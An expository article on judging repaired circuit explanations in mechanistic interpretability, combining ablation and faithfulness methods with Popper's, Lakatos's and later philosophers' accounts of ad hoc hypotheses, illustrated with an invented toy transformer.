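# Judging repaired circuit explanations by Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses

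## Circuits, counterexamples and the rule in brief

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Training produces that computation by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network gets its results. A common type of explanation is the *circuit explanation*, a claim that named parts of the network, each with a stated role, produce a given behaviour on a given range of inputs. Researchers test such claims by disabling parts and by trying new inputs. When a result goes against the claim, they often repair it instead of dropping it, by adding a part to the list, rewriting a role, narrowing the range of inputs or changing the test.

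Philosophers of science faced this situation long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed a rule for deciding when to keep a repaired theory, and anyone who makes or assesses a repair to a circuit explanation can ask whether the rule works there too.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token's position. In each layer, several *attention heads* and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) compute results from the stream and add them back to it. An attention head moves information between positions by giving a weight to each earlier token, taking information mainly from the tokens with high weights, and adding it to the stream at the current position. An MLP handles one position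 at a time.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Circuit researchers mostly look at differences between logits. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the network gives it about 20 times the probability, since e³ is roughly 20.

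GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 connections in it. There are so many connections because every part adds to the same stream and a later part can respond to any earlier one, which matters when a researcher removes a part.

### What a circuit explanation claims

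*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) defines a circuit as a set of nodes (attention heads and MLPs) and edges (the flow of information between them) in the network's computation graph. A circuit explanation adds each component's role, the algorithm the components carry out together, and the *scope*, which is the range of prompts for which the explanation is supposed to hold.

All four are easy to find in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a study of how a model labels a new sentence after a dozen labelled examples in its prompt, where the labels can be invented words such as "foo" and "bar". The components are groups of attention heads, and each group has a role: "writer" heads put the class of each example sentence into the stream at the label that follows it, "reader" heads at the end of the prompt find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them,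 and "brake" heads push the model away from the most recent label. The algorithm is a lookup in a table that the prompt has filled. The scope is two classes, up to twelve examples and three models of three to four billion parameters.

Evidence for one of these elements does not automatically support another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters, showing what it does, and showing how the components depend on each other. If removing a head damages the behaviour, the head matters, but several incompatible accounts of its role may fit the same damage.

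An invented case, small enough to compute by hand, will serve for the tests. Let a network with 48 heads complete prompts such as "Anna has the key. Ben has the map. The key is with", where the right next word is "Anna". The explanation names three heads:

- The owner head stores each owner's name in the stream at the object that the person has.
- The question head copies the object in question to the final position.
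- The lookup head, working at the final position, finds the earlier mention of that object and copies the stored name to the output.

Its proponents claim that it holds for lists of any length.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

*Ablation* means removing what a part contributes by replacing its output, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference prompts. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another prompt.

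Suppose that on the prompt above the lookup head adds 5 to Anna's logit and 2 to Ben's, while the rest of the network supplies 9 and 8. Averaged over prompts that ask about each person equally often, the head adds 3.5 to both names. On a prompt that asks about the map, it adds 2 to Anna and 5 to Ben. If nothing else in the network reacts, the results are these:

| Lookup head | Adds to Anna, Ben | Anna's logit | Ben's logit | Difference |
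|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, 2 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Zero ablation | 0, 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 3.5, 3.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1 |
| Resampling ablation (prompt about the map) | 2, 5 | 11 | 13 | −2 |

In this example, the word "the" always has a logit of 9.5. Zero ablation drops both names below it, so the network no longer outputs a name. Mean ablation leaves a name on top but removes most, though not all, of the information about which name. Resampling introduces the wrong answer. The three methods give different results for the same head on the same prompt, and none of these results is a mistake.

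The choice of ablation can even change which parts belong to the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. The network uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The connection therefore looks dispensable under resampling, which preserves this information, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. The program is known exactly, so the disagreement cannot come from ignorance about the network. As Miller and colleagues argue, the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

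*Patching* uses the same operation as resampling, but the researcher designs the other prompt to differ in one chosen respect. In the last row of the table, only the object in question differs, and replacing one head's output changes the answer from Anna to Ben. This is good evidence that the head carries the answer to that question. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a finer version called path patching, which replaces only what a head sends along chosen routes to later parts and leaves its other effects alone.

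*Faithfulness* turns the test around. The researcher keeps the circuit, ablates everything outside it, and measures how closely what is left reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Mueller and colleagues use the formula

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of behaviour such as the average logit difference, C is the circuit alone, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the invented network averages 4.0 when intact, 3.2 with only the three named heads working, and 0 with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0, or 0.8.

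A score of 0.8 is less reliable than it sounds because it depends on the scoring settings. Miller and colleagues rescored a published GPT-2 small circuit, originally scored at 87%, under other reasonable settings and got some results above 100% and some below zero. The average also hides a wide spread between individual prompts. Even a perfect score measures only how well the circuit reproduces the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the network. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can agree with the network on one prompt while computing a very different function over the rest.

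### Two ways to contradict an explanation

A *counterexample* is a reproducible result that the explanation, as stated, excludes. For example, according to the table, mean ablation of the lookup head should cut the logit difference from 4 to 1. If repeated experiments give 3.7 instead, the head that was supposed to deliver the answer seems nearly dispensable. It is also a counterexample if ablating a head outside the circuit ruins the answer.

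Results like 3.7 do occur. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads they thought wrote the answer in their circuit, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This is *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network make up for an ablated one. Hu and colleagues note that the amount varies from input to input, and they compare it to zebra finches, where suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once but a permanent lesion disrupts it only temporarily. In both cases, the experimenter measures the effect of the removal combined with the response of the remaining parts. A small drop therefore contradicts the claim that the network needs the head, but leaves open whether the head writes the answer when nothing has been removed.

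A counterexample can also come from a new prompt, without ablation. For example, the invented network might reliably complete "Anna has the key. Ben has the map. Carl has the lamp. The map is with" with "Carl". The stated algorithm matches objects to owners regardless of the number of people, so it excludes that answer. In that case, either the algorithm is wrong or its scope is too wide.

How much such a failure counts depends on what the researchers had claimed. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the attention that each reader head gives to matching labels. With constants fixed on twelve-example prompts, the formula also predicted attention on prompts with only one label per class, but it failed on prompts with eighteen examples. They claimed the formula only for prompts with up to twelve examples, so the failure contradicts a broader claim than theirs. They report the failure. If they had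 left it out, a reader of the final text could not tell whether they had set the limit from the start or added it because of the failure.

### Popper's rule and the list that can always grow

Under Popper's rule, a researcher may save a theory from a counterexample by adding an assumption, called an *auxiliary hypothesis*, only if the amended theory is more testable than the old one, meaning that it rules out more possible observations. An addition that restores agreement with the counterexample but has no further testable consequences is *ad hoc* and counts against the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also separates acceptable additions from ad hoc ones by whether they lead to new predictions that could turn out false.

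Some interpretability researchers already accept the standard behind the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of the field, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short of it. What to do after a failed test is less settled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to improve either the way they divided the network into parts or their account of what the parts do. That is sensible, but researchers studying circuits can always follow it too easily, by adding a missing component to the circuit.

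The in-context learning circuit in Qwen3-4B grew from 67 of the model's 1,152 heads to 189. Gao and Gao began by keeping the 67 heads and the late MLPs working at the end of the prompt and replacing the output of every other head there. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the 67 heads did no better than a random set of the same size. Performance was also measured by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one (in effect a logit difference). With replacements from closely matched prompts and twelve more heads found by a systematic screen, the circuit alone fell 0.28 short of the intact model's margin of 0.55 on one kind of label and 0.47 short of 1.14 on another. A later study of labels with meanings of their own added 110 heads, and the resulting 189 had margins of 0.89 and 1.26, both higher than the intact model's.

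A random set of heads does badly on the same test, and the 110 came from a different investigation, so it would be unfair to call this padding. But the score is not enough to justify the additions. If faithfulness means closeness to the whole network, 0.89 is 0.34 away from the network's 0.55, further than the 79 heads were on those labels.

If the list grows until it contains the whole network, the numerator and denominator in the formula above are equal, so f is exactly 1 for any behaviour and any ablation. The whole network also passes the test of *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the network to behave alike when the researcher knocks out the same parts in both. Miller and colleagues therefore call it trivially optimal for both faithfulness and completeness. This means that some set of additions will bring the faithfulness of any starting list to 1, however wrong the list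 is. But the claim that all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small together produce its output explains nothing. It assigns no roles and describes no algorithm, and no ablation or prompt could contradict it.

Researchers have ways to penalise circuit size. Wang and colleagues require every listed component to make a difference when certain others are removed, and Mueller and colleagues score methods over a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards. But size alone cannot distinguish ad hoc repairs from correct ones, because a correct repair may also enlarge the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers two components that jointly feed a third, which needs both for its full response. If the circuit lists only one of them, adding the other always improves faithfulness and is a discovery. An ad hoc addition would also improve the score and lengthen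 the list. To tell the two apart, we have to look at what else the addition commits its proponents to, such as a role for the new head that another experiment could refute.

A researcher can repair a failed explanation by changing the test as easily as by changing the list. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published circuit-finding settings on a single task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The circuits were not arbitrary, since at a fixed size they varied less than random ones. But a researcher whose explanation fails under one combination of settings has thousands of other defensible combinations to choose from, and switching after seeing the failure is also a repair.

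## What Popper's rule says and how it was amended

Popper developed his rule in response to philosophers who believed that no experiment can force scientists to give up a theory. These *conventionalists*, among them Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem, regarded the laws of nature as conventions that scientists choose for their simplicity. Physicists call a clock accurate only if it keeps time as the laws of mechanics require, so if a clock's readings contradict those laws, a conventionalist can conclude that the clock is inaccurate. In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935 in German, 1959 in English), Popper grants that this position is consistent and that logic alone cannot refute it. He therefore proposes rules for what scientists should do when a result contradicts a theory.

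### Four ways to save a theory

Popper lists four main ways to reconcile a theory with a result that conflicts with it, and proposes a countermeasure for each. The examples below use the invented network with three heads, which completed a prompt with "Carl" where the explanation predicted "Ben".

| Way to save the theory | Example | Popper's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Add an ad hoc hypothesis | "Something else in the network interfered on that prompt." | Accept an addition only if it makes the theory more testable |
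| Change a definition | "By a list we meant a list of two people." | Treat the altered theory as a new one and examine it again |
| Doubt the experimenter | "Whoever ran the prompt made a mistake." | Accept a repeatable result unless a counter-experiment goes against it |
| Doubt the theorist | "A better analyst will show how the three heads produce 'Carl'." | Ignore the promise until someone produces the derivation |

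A changed definition is easy to miss because nobody has to announce it. Popper discusses the philosopher Hans Cornelius, who held that the melting point of lead is part of what the word "lead" means. On this view, a metal that was like lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead, so no experiment could correct the stated melting point. Popper replies that the statement about lead's melting point refers to an element with a certain atomic structure, whatever name people give it. He allows useful changes of definition as long as scientists make them openly.

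These are rules of conduct because whether a theory is open to refutation depends on what its supporters do when a result goes against it, not just on its wording. Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black's lectures, published in 1803: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Anyone assessing a circuit explanation therefore needs to know its history as well as its final wording.

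### More testable, with one exemption

Popper explains "more testable" in terms of a theory's *potential falsifiers*, the conceivable reports of particular observations that the theory contradicts. A theory is falsifiable if it has at least one, and an acceptable addition gives it more. Popper also recommends treating every addition as an attempt to construct a new theory, and asking whether the new theory would be a real advance in knowledge.

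Popper allows one exception to his rule. If nobody can repeat an observation that contradicts a theory, scientists may attribute it to error, even though that assumption adds nothing testable. He calls the assumption harmless because it concerns a single occasion and is not part of the theory.

The exemption fits Popper's account of refutation. A few stray reports do not refute a theory; refutation requires a reproducible effect, described by a modest hypothesis that has itself survived testing. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", because anyone could go and look. When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked how often someone must actually reproduce an effect, Popper answered that in some cases not even once is necessary, as long as others can test the report. Circuit researchers can rarely appeal to the exemption, because a trained network's weights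 stay the same between experiments and another researcher can usually rerun the ablation that produced the conflicting result.

### Two examples and a correction

Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis is Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state. The principle limits how many electrons each shell can hold, so physicists can check it against the spectra and chemistry of many elements.

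His example of a bad one is the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. Physicists of the late nineteenth century thought that light travels at a fixed speed c through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular arms of an apparatus that moved through the ether with the Earth. If both arms have length L and the apparatus moves at speed v in the direction of one of them, the round trips should take

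- 2L / [c(1 − v²/c²)] along the direction of motion,
- 2L / [c√(1 − v²/c²)] across it.

The first time is longer, so rotating the apparatus should have produced a measurable shift. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size. FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If L in the first expression shrinks by that factor, the two times become equal at any speed.

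Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with experiment, whereas relativity theory predicted new effects. The first half of this was wrong. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, recounts how the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that the contraction hypothesis does make a prediction of its own. The test needs arms of different lengths, L₁ and L₂. With the contraction included, the travel times differ by

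2(L₁ − L₂) / [c√(1 − v²/c²)],

which still depends on v. As the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year, the difference should change too. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for such a change and found none.

Popper admitted the mistake in a footnote to the English edition. He kept the contraction hypothesis as an example of "degrees of adhocness", because it is less testable than special relativity. Kennedy and Thorndike had published their experiment in 1932, before Popper's book came out, so the hypothesis had already failed a test when he called it untestable. His error shows that a critic can't establish that a repair is untestable, and therefore ad hoc, just by not knowing of a test.

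### Neptune and Vulcan

In his later work Popper stated the rule in terms of independent tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his 1974 definition, which calls a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty but it "cannot be tested independently" of that difficulty. The original rule compares the testability of the whole theory before and after the addition, while the later one requires only a further test that the addition could fail.

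The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of a repair that meets this demand. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They used the deviations to calculate where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found it close to the predicted place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Popper's account of Marxism. When capitalism failed to collapse as predicted, Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries, but they did not say which actions had prevented the collapse or what to expect instead.

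Le Verrier later tried the same repair on Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's laws imply. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses but never found it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

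Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, treats the two proposals as alike except in their outcome. Each kept Newton's laws, was inferred from an anomaly and yielded a prediction that astronomers could check. Both satisfy Popper's rule, and Worrall criticizes Popper for giving too much weight to whether a theory makes extra predictions and too little to whether they come true. The rule works better as a test of whether a hypothesis is worth investigating. An astronomer in 1859 could have used it to justify searching for Vulcan, but not to conclude that Vulcan existed.

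Neptune also shows why it is hard to say that one theory rules out more than another. Adams and Le Verrier replaced the assumption of seven planets with one that contradicts it. The old theory ruled out an eighth planet anywhere, and the new theory ruled out an empty sky at the calculated place. Neither set of prohibitions contains the other, so comparing the sets cannot show that the new theory rules out more. As Worrall explains, Grünbaum showed in 1976 that this problem defeats the various definitions of content on which Popper had relied. Popper's numerical measure of content, 1 minus a theory's probability, also fails, because he held that every universal theory has a probability of zero, which gives them all the same content.

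Repairs to circuit explanations usually replace something too, such as a role, a scope or a list of parts. An assessor can't reasonably demand proof that the repaired version rules out more in total, but can ask whether it rules out any result that the old version allowed.

### Lakatos and the series of repairs

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, thought a theory should be judged together with its predecessors. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1970) describes science as a contest between *research programmes*. Researchers in a programme keep its central claims and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around them when results contradict their predictions. Each adjustment produces a new theory in a series. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation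 bears out some of these predictions. A series that fails either test is *degenerating*.

Lakatos does not count one more instance of a familiar pattern as an unexpected fact. He imagines someone who knows that one swan is white and proposes that all swans are. The proposal may lead to the discovery of a second white swan, but Lakatos sees no progress in that, because a new fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. By this standard, a circuit explanation predicts nothing new when it holds for another prompt of the kind used to build it.

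In a footnote Lakatos distinguishes three senses of "ad hoc", which he marks with numbers:

- A theory is ad hoc₁ if it predicts nothing beyond what its predecessor predicted.
- It is ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions and all of them fail.
- It is ad hoc₃ if it makes new predictions, perhaps even correct ones, but is only a patch that does not follow from the programme's own plan for developing its theories.

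The Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc₂ by this classification. Elie Zahar, who adopted the three senses, also counted a theory as ad hoc₂ if nobody had yet tested its new predictions. It is better to distinguish untested repairs from failed ones, because a failed repair has to be replaced, while the next step for an untested one is an experiment.

The third sense of "ad hoc" covers repairs that satisfy Popper's rule but still look poor. Lakatos complained that researchers in some fields, including social psychology, make one adjustment after another with no unifying idea, and occasionally make a correct prediction this way. A circuit explanation could fit this description if researchers add an attention head to it after every failed ablation, even if each new head passes its own test.

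Lakatos also denied that anyone can reach such verdicts immediately. He held that a theory is not falsified until a better one is available, and that a programme that seems refuted by an experiment may later explain it. He therefore thought it reasonable to set some counterexamples aside for a time. This is sound advice for a research community, but less helpful to someone who must decide now whether to rely on a repaired explanation.

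### Facts that the theorist has already used

Popper and Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if nobody knew it was true when the theory appeared. On that definition, how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, yet it seems to support his theory as strongly as a fresh discovery would. Zahar explained this by arguing that Einstein had not used the anomaly to construct the theory. Worrall and others developed this into *use-novelty*, the idea that a fact supports a theory only if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

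Worrall illustrates what this excludes with Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a giant comet had passed close to the Earth in biblical times and caused events such as the fall of the walls of Jericho. Several cultures that kept good records at the time recorded no catastrophe of that size. Velikovsky answered that the experience had traumatised these cultures into collective amnesia. The repaired theory correctly implies, as the original did not, that exactly these cultures left no records of the comet. But he had used the gaps in the records to decide which cultures had amnesia, so the gaps could not count in the theory's favour.

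A repair adjusted to fit one fact can still be supported by another. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Mars moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. This accounts for the periods when Mars seems to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers chose the size and speed of the epicycle to match these reversals, so the reversals do not support it. But if planets look brighter when they are closer, the epicycle also implies that Mars is brightest in the middle of a reversal, which is correct. In Copernicus's system, both facts follow from the Earth overtaking Mars, without any adjustment. Worrall concludes that the evidence gives Ptolemy's system some support and Copernicus's more.

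The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jarrett Leplin's objection to use-novelty, that a theorist's knowledge and intentions should have no such bearing on how good the theory is. It also gives a counterexample by Colin Howson. Someone repeatedly draws tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that a certain fraction are black, and infers that about the same fraction of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, although the person built it from them.

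Worrall makes a distinction that accounts for the urn example. Data that a researcher uses to fix a detail of a theory may be excellent evidence for that detail, given the basic theory, without being evidence for the basic theory. In the urn example, nobody doubts the basic theory that each draw comes at random from the same mixture, but with circuits the basic theory is often in dispute. A scan that ablates every head in turn may be good evidence about which head performs the lookup, if any does, without being evidence that the network performs a lookup at all.

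Outsiders seldom know which results a researcher used to build a theory. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that this doubt doesn't arise for evidence that did not yet exist, since no theorist could have fitted a theory to it. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, still denies that the order of theory and evidence matters. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a result obtained after the repair can be the easiest for an outsider to trust even if the order doesn't matter in itself. Worrall sometimes states his condition without referring to history, by asking whether the theory contains a quantity that could be adjusted to fit the fact. An outsider can check this from the theory alone.

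### Reasons instead of tests

Schindler thinks that Popper and his successors misidentified what is wrong with ad hoc hypotheses. For him, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from contrary data is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives good reason to believe it. Evidence must support both the theory and the background knowledge, since otherwise anyone could invent a theory to justify such a hypothesis.

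The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc in this sense, even before anyone saw the planet. Given Newton's laws, the deviations of Uranus were a good reason to expect another planet, and Schindler finds no sign that astronomers of the time thought the proposal improper. The contraction hypothesis was different because Lorentz had to assume that the forces holding matter together respond to motion through the ether as electrical forces do, and he admitted that there was no reason to assume this. In 1915 he defended the hypothesis with a reason rather than a test, writing to Einstein that it would have seemed less ad hoc if he had put more stress on his argument from these forces.

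The accounts differ most clearly over the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists called it ad hoc partly because they have to take many of the masses from experiment. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 gave the mechanism independent support but did not resolve any of these complaints. Schindler therefore considers it both well supported and ad hoc, but he does not want physicists to drop it. Max Planck also introduced the quantisation of energy ad hoc, and physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that gave a reason for it. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* similarly proposes calling a solution ad hoc if no explanation supports it or if it does not diagnose the problem.

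Schindler's survey of 492 scientists and 86 philosophers only partly supports his account. Most respondents considered ad hoc hypotheses second-best and only a minority rejected them outright, which agrees with his tolerance of Planck and the Higgs mechanism. But natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers all understood ad hocness in terms of independent testability and adjustable parameters, much as Popper and Worrall had. Reasons for a hypothesis also cannot replace tests of it, because Le Verrier had much the same kind of reason for Vulcan as for Neptune. Reasons are most useful before any test has been done. They also vary in strength, which allows for degrees of ad hocness that one can try to express in a formula.

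### Bamford's objections

Bamford (1989) makes a more radical criticism in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, arguing that Popper described a practice that does not exist. He takes "refute" in its ordinary sense of proving something false. In that sense, nobody can refute Newton's law of gravitation if it is true, and if someone has refuted it, positing another planet cannot undo the proof. Bamford calls the notion of avoiding a refutation incoherent. He argues that Popper made it plausible by using "refutation" sometimes for a proof that a theory is false and sometimes for a mere result against it.

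Neptune is Bamford's main case as well. To predict the path of Uranus, astronomers needed Newton's law and the assumption that they knew of everything that affected the planet. The failed prediction would have counted against the law only if they had good reason to believe this assumption. They knew so little about the space beyond Uranus that the assumption was only a convenience. Adams and Le Verrier were therefore rational to give it up, and they were not protecting a law that was in danger.

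A Popperian can concede this and still keep the rule. The rule applies to the theory that a repair produces, and it makes sense whether or not anyone has avoided anything. It requires only a result that contradicts the old combination of law and assumptions, and by Bamford's own account the astronomers had such a result.

Bamford also denies that a loss of empirical content is a fault, although Popper counted it as one. In a standard example that Schindler discusses, people who believe that all bread nourishes discover that bread from one region of France does not, and make an exception for it. The amended statement is better than the original, even though the original ruled out more, because the original is false. The amended statement also rules out something new if the exception is that bread from the region never nourishes, since a nourishing loaf from there would refute it. It rules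 out nothing new if the exception is only that such bread may or may not nourish.

The best reply is that a loss of content can be an improvement, but researchers should acknowledge the loss. If a circuit explanation fails on lists of three people and researchers then restrict it to lists of two, they have corrected an error but also withdrawn a claim. The explanation's earlier successes with two people still count, but researchers should not present the narrower version as having survived the test with three.

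Bamford prefers a different complaint, circularity, which Popper had also raised. An explanation seems circular if the only reason to believe the hypothesis is the fact it explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bamford later argued that even this is not strictly circular, because the fact is evidence for the hypothesis while the hypothesis explains the fact, and these are different relations. Either way, a successful independent test removes the worry by giving a second reason to believe the hypothesis.

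### A working version in three questions

The corrections to Popper's rule can be combined in three questions about a repair:

1. Does the repair forbid anything new, that is, some result that the old version allowed and that played no part in making the repair?
2. Has anyone tested any of that?
3. Did the repair pass?

If the answer to the first question is no, the repair is ad hoc in Popper's sense, at least until someone finds an overlooked consequence. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the repair is a proposal that still needs an experiment. A repair that forbids something new and then fails the test has failed in the same way as the hypothesis of the planet Vulcan. Three favourable answers justify keeping the repair for now, but they do not guarantee that it is true or well motivated, since Ptolemy's epicycle also meets all three conditions.

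Suppose again that ablating the lookup head in the invented network should have cut the logit difference from 4 to 1, but repeated experiments gave 3.7. One repair is to say that other parts of the network made up for the loss. If its proponents don't say which parts or by how much, the repair would fit any result between 1 and 4 equally well, and it fails at the first question, much as the appeal to unnamed counter-revolutionaries does.

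Another repair is to name a backup head, which adds nothing while the lookup head works and adds the missing 2.7 when it does not. If the researchers found this head by looking for one whose contribution rises after the ablation, they need a result other than that rise to test the repair. They can keep the lookup head ablated and replace the backup head's output with the output it gives, under the same ablation, on the prompt about the map. If the backup head favours Ben there as strongly as it favoured Anna before, the difference should fall from 3.7 to 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and the answer should change from Anna to Ben. The repaired explanation rules out the answer staying the same, which the old explanation allowed because it gave the backup head no role.

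## First step: record what the explanation forbids

Under the working version of Popper's rule, an assessor first checks whether a repair forbids anything that the old explanation allowed. This requires knowing what the old explanation forbade, but claims about circuits often don't specify that. If researchers say only that three heads "are involved in" a behaviour, almost any ablation result fits the claim, and they can change their account later without anyone noticing that they repaired it.

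Complaints about this predate most circuit research. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, especially in its use of saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter) and descriptions of single neurons. They advised researchers to use intuitions as starting points for falsifiable hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* says causal and mechanistic work comes closer to this standard, though often without clear criteria for success and failure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, also found none.

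### From a vague claim to one that can fail

The claim "a few heads in this network look up who owns what" doesn't name the heads, so no single experiment can refute it. If one set of heads fails, another might still work. Similarly, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one working example proves that some circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. The invented network with 48 heads has 1,177 sets of two heads or fewer.

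Here is a version of the claim that can fail:

| Element | What the researchers write down |
|---|---|
| Components | The owner, question and lookup heads, and no other attention head |
| Roles | The first stores each owner's name at the object, the second copies the object in question to the final position, the third writes the owner's name to the output |
| Scope | Prompts that list two to four people with one object each and then ask about one object |
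| Ablation | Mean ablation, averaged over 500 prompts of this form that ask about each person equally often |
| Metric | The right owner's logit minus the highest logit of anyone else in the prompt, averaged over 200 new prompts |
| Thresholds | The claim fails if ablating the lookup head leaves an average above 2, if ablating any head outside the three lowers the average by more than 1, or if the intact network names the wrong person on over 5% of the prompts for any list length |
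| Date | 1 March, before anyone has written the 200 prompts |

Both earlier counterexamples now break specific thresholds. An average of 3.7 after ablating the lookup head breaks the first. The network breaks the third if it regularly answers "Carl" when Ben has the map, and nobody can reply that the claim covered only two people. Adding a backup head changes the first row, so a reader can see that the explanation now has four heads and ask what the fourth one forbids.

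The ablation and the metric belong in the record because, as Hu and colleagues put it, measurement choices are part of the evidence. It is just as important to record which prompts the explanation covers. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) studied how GPT-2 small continues "Alice" with "walks" but "Alice and Bob" with "walk". A small fraction of the network came close to full performance on the basic prompts, but more complex prompts needed substantially more of the network. A claim to have found "the circuit for verb conjugation" would therefore be right or wrong depending on which prompts its author meant.

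The threshold of 2 lies between 1, the value the explanation predicts, and 4, the value expected if the head does nothing. A threshold very close to the prediction would forbid more, but it would also take many more prompts to test. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the amount of testing needed to certify a circuit claim grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold. Suppose the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. Separating a true average of 1 from a threshold of 2 by two standard errors takes (2 × 2 / 1)² = 16 prompts. With a threshold of 1.1, it takes (2 × 2 / 0.1)² = 1,600.

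### The Mechanistic Validity criterion

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits whose website names no author, formally requires this kind of record. Under its *Construct Validity*, researchers must name a metric m, a threshold τ and a dataset D before they collect evidence, and a circuit C is disconfirmed if m(C, D) < τ. For example, "faithfulness below 0.50 on paraphrased prompts under resampling ablation" qualifies, but "if faithfulness is low" does not, because it has no threshold.

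Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* uses as its worked example the claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a primary place where the network computes subject–verb agreement. The metric is *interchange intervention accuracy*. The experimenter copies part of an activation from one prompt into another, such as from a plural sentence into a singular one, and counts how often the output changes to match the copied information. A search procedure first learns which direction in the activation to copy, and a random direction serves as the baseline. The claim fails if the score on 200 held-out prompts is less than 0.10 above the baseline in at least two of three random seeds.

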